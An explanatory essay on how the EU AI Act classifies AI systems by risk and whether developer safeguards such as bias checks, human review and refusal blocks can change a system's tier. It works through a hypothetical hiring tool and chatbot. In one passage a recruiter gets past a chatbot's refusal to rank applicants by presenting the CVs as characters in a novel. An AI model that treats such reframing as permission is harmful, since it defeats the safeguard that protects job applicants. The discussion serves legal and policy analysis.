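# Developer safeguards and risk classification under the EU AI Act

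## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the tier determines what a system's developer and professional users must do. Developers often build in safeguards, which are measures that prevent or reduce harm, such as a filter on the system's output or a required human check. Whether such safeguards should move a system into a lower tier, with lighter duties, is a question of policy and partly of legal interpretation.

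Suppose a company develops a tool that scores job applicants' CVs. It tests the scores for bias by sex and age, corrects what it finds, and designs the product so that a recruiter must review the ranking and sign off before any applicant is rejected. The tool is still high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software for recruitment among its examples of high-risk uses. The recruiter's sign-off does not by itself change the tool's classification, because Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

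The developer can fairly complain that it carries the same duties as a rival whose tool has no bias testing and no reviewer, even though its own tool is presumably safer. But an outsider has little reason to trust the tests or the reviewer's sign-off without documents, logs and a regulator entitled to see them, which the high-risk duties provide.

### The four tiers

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The highest-risk category consists of practices that the Act bans outright. The European Commission's overview counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth, which took effect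 on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Whether it applies to systems with some other purpose depends partly on whether the developer has adequate safeguards.

High-risk systems, the next category, are lawful only if the companies behind them meet a long set of requirements. Below them are systems with transparency duties only. For example, a chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and the developer of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. A high-risk system that also does one of these things carries both sets of duties. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry no specific duties, although under Article 4 every company that develops or professionally uses AI is still expected to support the AI literacy of its staff.

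The high-risk tier imposes a dozen or so duties, compared with one or two in the tier below, and there is no separate tier for high-risk uses with good safeguards. The closest to an intermediate category is the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems on the high-risk list that have little influence on decisions. A developer that relies on this exemption avoids the main duties but must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

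The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in a separate chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The model is the trained component, and the system is the product that someone builds around it. A hiring tool that runs on a general-purpose model therefore falls under the Act's risk tiers, while the model itself falls under the chapter on models.

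### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys, or a safety component of such a product. A safety component is roughly a part that protects people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Second, the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks that the product meets its legal requirements. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

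The applicant-ranking tool takes the other route, through Article 6(2) and Annex III. This annex is a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services, public and private
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The list covers only particular uses within each area. In education, for instance, it includes exam scoring, and in essential services it includes credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan.

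Classification on both routes starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. The legislators judged in advance how much harm whole classes of product and use are likely to do, so the developer does not begin by estimating this for its own product. This is the main reason why bias testing does so little to change the classification of the example company's tool, which is used for hiring, one of the listed uses.

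The European Commission reviews the list in Annex III every year and may add, amend or remove uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, according to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Each change applies to every company that provides systems for that use, so a developer with an unusually safe hiring tool would benefit only if hiring tools of that kind in general came off the list.

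### Who classifies, and what follows

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Providers classify their own systems. They do not need an authority to approve the classification before the system goes on sale, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, supervise it and can challenge it afterwards. A provider in doubt can ask those authorities or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Article 80(7) provides for fines if a provider has misclassified an Annex III system as not high-risk in order to circumvent the requirements. Providers still save money by classifying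 a system as not high-risk, and any rule that gave credit for safeguards would have to account for that incentive.

Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has exclusive responsibility for supervising a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first rule has exceptions, including for regulated products and critical infrastructure. For example, the AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that an AI laboratory built on its own model and sold, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a recruitment company licensed the model and built it.

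Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned a general office chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could meet the third condition and take on the full set of provider duties.

Those duties are considerable. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) names risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers and human oversight as subjects that the requirements address. With the remaining articles added, a provider of a high-risk system must:

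- run a risk management process over the system's whole life (Article 9);
- use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and examine the data for bias (Article 10);
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12);
- give deployers usable instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it (Articles 13 and 14);
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
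- keep a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment (Articles 17 and 43);
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73).

Deployers also have duties, and some must assess how a system from the Annex III list will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

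Bias testing and human sign-off, the two safeguards that the hiring company might cite to argue for a lower tier, overlap with what Articles 10 and 14 would require anyway. Beyond these, the high-risk tier mostly adds documentation, logging, monitoring and incident reporting. The hiring company would carry out its own conformity assessment before launch, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that can require an independent assessor.

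Some duties are already lighter for smaller companies. The amended Act lets smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, and it makes the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size. It has no general provision that lightens duties for providers with strong safeguards.

### When the rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 6, which contains the classification rule, follows the same timetable, except for the paragraph that requires the Commission to issue guidelines.

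Missing technical standards were a major reason for the delay. The EU's standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's timeline, those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

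For systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. The amending regulation's recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A hiring tool first sold in 2026 could thus stay outside the high-risk duties for years if its maker left the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. One drawback is that a provider that redesigns an old product to make it safer might become subject to the full duties if the redesign is large enough.

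The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups complained the text leaves legal uncertainty and could place too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk tier. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, writes that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

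Even the final guidelines will not be binding. As the Commission acknowledges in the draft, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice the guidelines will matter well before any judgment, because market surveillance authorities are likely to start from them and a provider that departs from them will want to document its reasons. The draft also predates the final text of the amending regulation and is out of date in places, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict. For example, the draft's passage on the grace period still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026.

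### Kinds of safeguard

"Safeguard" covers measures that work at different stages. Recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation lists measures for the new ban on sexual imagery, but the list is useful more widely. Some measures shape the model before release. Data cleaning removes harmful or misleading material from the training data. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might remove details that act as proxies for an applicant's ethnicity. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as a request to undress the person in a photograph.

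Other measures operate while the system is running. A guardrail screens the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the result before it reaches the user. An image generator can use such a filter to block a nude picture it has just made. Usage restrictions limit who may use the system or for what purpose. For example, a provider might open its hiring tool only to verified employers, or forbid customers of a general chatbot to rank applicants with it. Abuse detection identifies suspicious patterns across many requests so that the provider can suspend an account, while a notice-and-action mechanism lets outsiders report harmful output and have it addressed. Human review, such as the recruiter's sign-off, has a person check the system's output before it takes effect.

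Testing belongs with these measures, but a bias test reduces risk only if the provider corrects the problems it reveals.

Most of the measures in recital 12 guard against misuse, but an applicant can suffer unfair treatment even when the provider and the employer use the hiring tool exactly as planned. Refusals and filters do little to prevent this, so protection has to come mainly from bias correction and human review.

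The measures also differ in who controls them. A provider that runs its system on its own servers can update a filter quickly and watch for abuse. Once it releases the model for anyone to download, users can remove the filter, and the provider sees little of what they do. Recital 12 accounts for this by tying the corrective measures expected of a provider to how it distributes the system, with open-source release as the example. Providers have even less control over human review. A provider of hiring software can require a click before a rejection is sent, but whether the recruiter has read the CV depends on the employer.

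## Risk before and after safeguards

Giving credit for these safeguards means comparing the risk with and without them. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm if none were in place, and they call the risk that remains afterward residual risk. In a hiring tool, the inherent risk is what applicants would face from the raw scores, and the residual risk is what they still face after the provider has corrected the scores for bias and a recruiter has checked the ranking. The Act's definition of risk in Article 3(2) fits both.

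The Act considers risk before and after safeguards at different points. Its risk tiers rest on the legislature's advance judgment of whole kinds of use, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, only if its risk at least equals that of uses already listed. Article 9 applies to individual products and requires the provider of a high-risk system to bring its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, to an acceptable level.

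The tiers measure inherent risk only approximately. Gasiola and colleagues describe the starting point as the risk that a system would pose without regulatory intervention. Some providers would test for bias even without a legal requirement, and a legislator considering hiring software in general may have taken such ordinary precautions into account. The tiers do not reflect how one company's precautions compare with those of its competitors.

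Every system that complies with Article 9 has an acceptable residual risk. If that alone were enough to leave the high-risk tier, every compliant system would leave it. This is the basis for the objection that counting safeguards when classifying a system would be circular.

Safeguards and context affect how the duties apply within the tier. Article 8(1) ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Gasiola and colleagues read it as scaling the requirements to the particular system's risks. A few classification rules also depend on the individual case. The ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and the Article 6(3) exemption covers listed systems that pose no significant risk.

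### A worked example

Risk can be much higher before safeguards than after them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the hiring tool scores 2 million applications a year and, without safeguards, wrongly screens out a qualified applicant because of age or sex in 1 of every 1,000. That makes 2,000 harms a year. If the provider adds an automatic bias check that catches 99% of these errors, 20 harms remain, or 100 if the check catches only 95%.

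The weaker check leaves five times as many people harmed, even though the two catch rates sound similar. The checks would be hard to tell apart with a small test. Given 20 known errors, a check with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 20 about 36% of the time.

Suppose a recruiter also reviews the ranking and, like the bias check, catches 99% of errors. If the recruiter's mistakes are independent of the check's, the review reduces the remaining 20 harms a year to 0.2, or one every five years. But the recruiter may work from a summary that the tool wrote, and a summary that omits an applicant's relevant experience could mislead both the check and the recruiter. If both fail in the same cases, the review prevents none of the 20 harms.

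The general formula is:

expected harms = N × p × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here N is the number of uses, p is the probability of harm per use without safeguards, a is the share of errors that the bias check catches, and b is the share that the recruiter catches *among the errors that the check missed*. If the recruiter catches half of those, 10 harms remain. A provider that tests the recruiter's review on a random sample of all errors therefore does not measure b, and may overstate the protection a hundredfold. For this reason, some regulatory schemes count only safeguards that fail independently.

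| Safeguards | Risk per use | Expected harms a year | Chance of at least one harm in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | virtually 100% |
| Bias check, 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 100 | virtually 100% |
| Bias check, 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | virtually 100% |
| Bias check and review, both 99%, independent failures | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| Bias check and review, both 99%, failures in the same cases | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | virtually 100% |

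With the 99% check alone, the product has a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing harm per use, but only about a 2 in a billion chance of going a whole year without causing any, assuming that harms occur independently. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the risk depends on whether one counts a single interaction that causes harm or any harm during the year, and the Act does not settle which to use. They give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects accumulate over many posts and users.

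The inherent risk can be harder to establish than the residual risk. A provider can switch off an output filter in a test and count what gets through, but data cleaning and refusal training change the model itself, so the provider has no unprotected version to test unless it kept or built one. Any rule that rewarded the reduction in risk would also reward a provider for overstating how dangerous its product was before safeguards. A rule based on residual risk alone would avoid that problem.

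Counting harms also treats them all as equal. The 20 that remain may be the most serious, or may all fall on one group, such as applicants over 60.

### Combining probability and severity

Article 3(2) defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but gives no formula. Gasiola and colleagues write that neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the Act nor its later guidelines gave a method for calculating risk, and they set out three ways to read "combination".

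The simplest method, expected risk, multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. If an unfair rejection counts as one unit of severity, the hiring tool with its 99% check scores 20 a year. A system with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a harm a million times as severe scores only 1. Many people would still want regulators to look at the second system first, and the paper treats this as a blind spot of the method.

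A balancing analysis weighs the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the reduction in risk that regulation would bring, and the costs of regulation for providers, deployers and authorities. The legislature then chooses the lowest tier at which the overall balance is acceptable. On this account, a system's purpose can change its tier. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it as a high-risk use for medical or safety reasons. Those purposes can justify the system even if it intrudes on the worker just as much.

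Under a severity-first approach, a regulator first assesses how bad the harm from a system would be, and estimates its probability only for systems above some severity threshold. A regulator that started with probability would classify different systems as high-risk.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach combined with balancing. The ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions for certain purposes, but none for systems that are unlikely to cause harm. They read Annex III as a list of uses where the harm would be severe, with low probability considered only afterwards, under Article 6(3). They infer this approach from the Act's structure, because Article 3(2) does not rank probability and severity, but it explains the bans better than expected risk does.

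If they are right, most safeguards have little effect on the initial classification, because they lower the probability of harm but not its severity. An unfair rejection is just as bad for the applicant whether it happens once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000. A few measures do lower severity. For instance, a wrong score would do less damage if a rejected applicant could have a person reconsider the application before the employer filled the job.

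Severity is hard to quantify, particularly for fundamental rights. The Commission's impact assessment concluded that effects on these rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts do sometimes set amounts. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms on a coarse scale instead. A ranking helps a regulator decide which systems to examine first, but ranks alone cannot be multiplied by probabilities, as the expected-risk formula requires. The severity-first approach is more workable because it needs only a ranking and a threshold.

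This leaves providers with choices that they have reason to make in their own favour. The paper calls it "risk hacking" when a provider picks whichever interpretation of risk suits it and so places its system in too low a tier or does too little to make it safe. For example, a provider could report risk per use when the yearly total would look alarming. It could also collect little data, because on a strictly frequentist view, which equates probability with observed frequency, a harm that has never appeared in the data has a probability of zero.

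In the worked example, the unprotected tool causes 2,000 harms a year. A provider that observed only 500 uses would have a 61% chance of seeing no harm, and could then report a risk of zero. A more cautious analyst with the same results would take the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and could rule out only rates above about 6 in 1,000, or 12,000 harms a year.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least expose a selective choice among them. They expect smaller companies to find the cost of this hardest to absorb. The methods are also immature. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, find that current approaches to assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or specific to one domain, without broad testing in real organisations.

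Risk hacking is so far a prediction based on providers' incentives, because the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. The prediction seems reasonable, and it is a reason against letting a provider's own estimate of residual risk decide its system's risk tier.

### What Article 9 requires

The 2026 amendments postponed Article 9 but did not change its wording. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, marks no changes. The article requires a documented process that the provider keeps up to date for as long as the system is in use.

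The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and consider any further risks that monitoring reveals after sale. When the hiring tool is used as intended, its scores might disadvantage older applicants. A foreseeable misuse might be for an employer to reject everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs.

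Under paragraph 3, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or through technical information. Residual risk in the legal sense can therefore be smaller than the risk that applicants face. For example, if an employer is determined to discriminate and will misuse any ranking, part of that risk may fall outside the provider's calculation.

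The provider then adopts measures to address the risks, and the order in which paragraph 5 lists them matters. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For example, it might stop the hiring tool from using graduation dates, which reveal an applicant's age. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate, such as the bias check and the recruiter's sign-off. Finally, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. An employer needs to know, for example, if scores are less reliable for applicants with long career breaks. Even if the provider warns employers about such a problem, it must still fix it in the design where feasible.

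When choosing measures, the provider must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. A sign-off that works for a trained recruiter may do little for a shop manager who hires twice a year. The provider must also consider how the measures interact, since correcting for bias can reduce accuracy for some applicants. Finally, it must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the tool to select apprentices.

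The provider tests the system to find the right measures and to show that it performs consistently. Testing must take place before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has already defined. This stops the provider from choosing a threshold to fit its results, but it can still choose a lenient one. If the hiring company decides beforehand that 1 harm in 10,000 uses is tolerable, the 95% bias check passes comfortably, even though 100 harms a year remain.

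Last, the provider has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall risk can be unacceptable even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable. For example, ten hazards that each still cause 20 harms a year cause 200 in total.

The article requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides this. In practice, the provider usually decides first, in its own conformity assessment. By the time a market surveillance authority disagrees, the system may already have processed many applications.

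### How much reduction is enough

Article 9 does not define an acceptable risk, and legal scholars have disputed whether cost may count in deciding what is acceptable. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, because a provider can almost always do a little more and the phrase sets no limit.

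Their evidence comes from medical devices, whose EU rules also use the phrase "as far as possible". Those rules add that reducing a risk must not worsen the overall balance of benefit and risk, a qualification the AI proposal lacks. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk-management standard for devices that treated "as far as possible" like "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that allows some weighing of cost. A later European version of the standard excluded economic considerations.

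The independent bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about how far to reduce risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to record economic considerations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a strict rule can encourage companies to hide the trade-offs they make anyway. The evidence supports this, but it comes from one industry and does not show that devices became less safe.

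They favoured the European Parliament's proposed 2023 amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. They argued that when a company states its trade-off openly, others can examine it. But a provider is hardly neutral when it weighs its own costs against other people's rights, so they also wanted detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

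The final Act replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", which still does not mention cost. Other parts of Article 9 are more flexible. They cover risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate and ask for an "appropriate balance" among measures. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets Article 9 as a whole to require providers to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. On this reading, a provider may stop adding measures once a further one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

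Suppose the recruiter's review in the worked example costs €1 million a year and prevents 19.8 harms, or roughly €50,000 per harm. If only technical feasibility counts, the provider must add the review. If gross disproportion is a defence, the answer depends on how serious an unfair rejection is, and few people would accept the same defence if the harm were a death. The calculation also depends on the recruiter and the bias check failing independently. If they miss the same cases, the review prevents no additional harm.

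Teichmann's reading is probably more workable, and it allows open discussion of cost. The Act's wording supports it better for control measures, which the provider adds "where appropriate", than for design changes, which depend on feasibility. The Commission's position on medical devices is also a reason not to assume that strict wording in EU product law contains an implied exception for unreasonable cost. The question will remain open until the Commission or the Court of Justice addresses it.

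Teichmann notes that the duty refers to the state of the art, so a risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable once better methods are in general use. If most hiring tools came to use checks that catch 99% of errors, a provider whose check catches 95% would find it harder to defend the extra 80 harms a year, even though its own product had not changed. For the same reason, a lower risk tier granted because of a safeguard would need regular review.

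Teichmann observes that the Act contains no numerical thresholds for harm to rights. A remaining bias that produced systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable, even if the total harm were small. If the 20 applicants whom the hiring tool still treats unfairly are scattered at random, the provider can argue that the risk is tolerable. That argument is much weaker if nearly all of them are over 60.

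### The draft risk-management standard

The May 2026 draft of the European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the preview in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft also includes a process for setting the criteria, a separate process for overall residual risk, and an annex on interference with fundamental rights.

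The draft defines harm to include interference with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. For example, reading an applicant's personal data without consent interferes with a right, so a provider that counted only unfair rejections would underestimate the harm its hiring tool does. The draft's definition of probability includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, so the estimate can account for safeguards such as human review. The draft does not require a numerical measure of severity.

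The draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, and notes that this need not include research that is still experimental. A better bias check in one laboratory would not immediately raise the standard for everyone else. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A company that sells hiring software would have to turn those values into a criterion, though it has no special insight into them.

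The legal presumption of compliance takes effect once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal. If it cited the current draft unchanged, a provider could be presumed to comply with Article 9 while using acceptance criteria it had set itself. The standard would make those criteria explicit and documented, so they should be easier to challenge. But providers could still engage in the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues describe, by adjusting the criteria instead of the risk estimate.

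The draft is still open to change. DIN (2026), the German standards body, held its public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations in charge, decided that they may skip the final formal vote on AI standards if the enquiry is favourable. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they skip the vote on the risk-management standard, critics of its approach to acceptable risk may see no change before providers start to rely on it.

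On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency would help job applicants and their representatives see how the standard's drafters treat acceptable risk, though the draft still lets each provider set the criteria for its own product.

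## Intended purpose, misuse and technical limits on use

Article 9 applies only to systems that are already high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, the tier depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider has to show that a safeguard changes that purpose for it to affect classification. Most safeguards do not, as when a bias check makes a hiring tool fairer but leaves it a hiring tool. If a general chatbot refuses to assess job applicants, however, its provider can argue that hiring is not one of its purposes.

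### Safer uses and excluded uses

*Article 3* of the Act, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Nearly all the entries in Annex III cover systems "intended to be used" for some task, and the European Commission's draft guidelines equate this phrase with intended purpose. They conclude that classification under Article 6(2) depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not change this classification, although the reviewer's role can help show that a system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. The same reasoning should apply to bias checks and accuracy improvements.

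A technical limit can help keep a system outside the Act's high-risk entries. The Commission gives the example of a system on a border authority's vessel that detects obstacles, including people in the water. If the provider intends the system only for collision avoidance and technically limits it to that use, it falls outside the entry on border control. A system with the same sensors falls within the entry if its provider intends it to help officers intercept people. Similarly, a tool that estimates crowd size at a border crossing falls outside the entry as long as its design prevents it from detecting individuals or sending alerts about them.

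A practical test is whether the system would still perform the listed task if the safeguard worked perfectly. A hiring tool with a perfect bias check would still rank applicants, whereas a chatbot that refused every request to rank them would not. Restricting a listed use to a smaller group does not avoid high-risk classification. For example, the Commission classifies a tool for recruiting only apprentices as high-risk.

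Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Because it falls outside the intended purpose, such misuse does not make a system high-risk. Providers must address it under Article 9 only if the system is already high-risk. The provider of a general chatbot that is not high-risk has no Article 9 duty to address employers' use of it to rank applicants, however predictable that use is. This gives providers a reason to describe a profitable use as misuse.

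### Reading the purpose from the provider's materials

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the European Commission's draft guidelines are meant to limit this. Paragraph 10 repeats the two definitions. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and intended use unambiguously, and set out each context if there are several.

Paragraph 12 deals with systems that have many possible uses. If a system's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose. The system is then high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. On this approach, a company that markets an assistant for any task at work and never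 mentions hiring would have a high-risk system.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that, under the paragraph, it is also insufficient to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of service if the provider promotes those uses through its presentation, examples or product positioning. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its materials.

Law firms disagree about when a disclaimer keeps a system out of the high-risk category. Gowling WLG advises that providers cannot rely on one if customers are realistically going to use the system for high-risk purposes. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* treats a system as high-risk if the provider fails to exclude those uses consistently. SRD's reading is closer to the text, because under paragraph 12 a disclaimer fails when the provider's own presentation contradicts it. The paragraph does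 not extend this to disclaimers that customers are merely likely to ignore. If likely use were decisive, almost every capable chatbot would be high-risk, and the Act's separate category of foreseeable misuse would cover little for such systems.

Even on the narrower reading of paragraph 12, the Commission stretches the Act's wording by using foreseeability to widen the intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and does not mention foreseeability, which is part of the neighbouring definition of misuse. In the Commission's defence, a company that advertises an assistant for everything has arguably specified hiring by implication. The argument is weaker if the company advertises a few ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising meetings, and does not mention hiring.

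Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission accepts that capability alone does not make a system high-risk. Software for evaluating tender offers is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, but it falls within the recruitment entry if its use amounts in practice to selecting the person rather than the offer.

Paragraph 13 confirms that providers classify their own systems. They must classify a system before it goes on the market, even if no one has used it for a listed task yet.

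### What a technical block adds

Paragraphs 10 to 14 do not mention technical blocks. The clearest support for taking them into account comes from the European Commission's discussion of elections. Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote. According to paragraph 437 of the draft, general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against this use fall outside the entry. Examples include a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice and one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections.

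In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy, a democracy-support network, infers conversely that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as high-risk, like a dedicated voting-advice tool. It asks the Commission to state this openly and to specify which safeguards are sufficient. The inference is plausible but does not follow from paragraph 437 alone, which also excludes systems that are only "incidentally capable" of influencing voters. Paragraph 12 supports it better, at least for chatbots that companies market for every purpose.

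A block can strengthen a written exclusion by making the excluded use less feasible, and feasibility is one of the factors in paragraph 12. A block is also better evidence of what the provider intends, because building one costs money and loses some customers, while adding a sentence to the terms of service costs almost nothing.

A technical block cannot replace a written exclusion, because the Act ties a system's intended purpose to the information the provider supplies. If a chatbot refuses to rank job applicants but the provider's brochure advertises help with every personnel decision, the provider's position is inconsistent.

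It is unclear whether a provider needs a block at all. The remedy stated in paragraph 12 is to describe the limits better, although the phrase "merely asserting" might suggest that words are never enough. A written exclusion that the provider repeats consistently and never undermines may therefore be sufficient. An authority could still ask why the provider left an obvious high-risk use open when it could easily have blocked it.

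### When users get past the block

Suppose a recruiter tells the chatbot that ten CVs belong to characters in a novel, asks which character would make the best accountant, and gets an answer. If the provider has genuinely excluded recruitment, this is misuse, and one such use does not make the chatbot high-risk under the draft's general principles.

The word "sufficient" in the elections passage implies that some blocks are too weak to count. The passage does not set a maximum failure rate or test method, and it does not require the provider to repair a block after users learn to get around it. Requiring a perfect block would make the exclusion useless, because no block stops every attempt. But if a filter fails whenever a user rewords the request, an authority could reasonably give it no more weight than a disclaimer.

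A provider might learn from its logs that thousands of recruiters get past the block every week. The draft does not explain whether ignoring this evidence changes the system's intended purpose. The answer is clearer if the sales team starts to present those recruiters as satisfied customers, because the provider's own materials then promote the blocked use.

Where this line falls matters because a successful exclusion removes all the high-risk duties for that use, while even a bias check that prevents 99% of unfair rejections removes none. Providers therefore have a stronger legal incentive to exclude hiring, perhaps with a mediocre block, than to make the chatbot safer for hiring. Applicants benefit from the exclusion only if employers stop using the chatbot to assess them.

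### A chatbot that refuses to rank applicants

Suppose an AI company sells a general assistant that refuses to rank job applicants, and all the company's materials exclude using it for recruitment decisions. The assistant should fall outside the recruitment entry in Annex III, by analogy with the chatbot that refuses to give voting advice. This is only an analogy, because the draft's recruitment examples do not include a general-purpose chatbot.

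The assistant would also have to refuse more than ranking. The European Commission interprets the entry as covering suitability scores, comparisons of a candidate with a job description, and competence profiles that affect shortlisting. If the assistant declines to rank applicants but gives each one a mark out of ten, the recruiter can rank them by sorting the marks. Under the draft, a system that combines several modules is high-risk if their joint output materially influences decisions in a listed use, even if some of the modules would be exempt on their own.

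A block can also be too broad. The Commission excludes tools that help candidates adapt their own CVs from the recruitment entry, as long as only the candidate sees the advice. A filter that rejected every request containing a CV would prevent this harmless use. A better filter would have to tell recruiters from applicants, often from the wording of the request alone.

Even a well-designed block on recruitment use does not determine the assistant's risk tier, because Annex III lists other high-risk uses. If the company markets the assistant broadly and does not exclude exam scoring or credit scoring, paragraph 12 could make it high-risk on the basis of those uses. To avoid high-risk classification, the provider of a general-purpose system needs to exclude every Annex III use that the system could feasibly serve.

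### The same chatbot, advertised for recruitment

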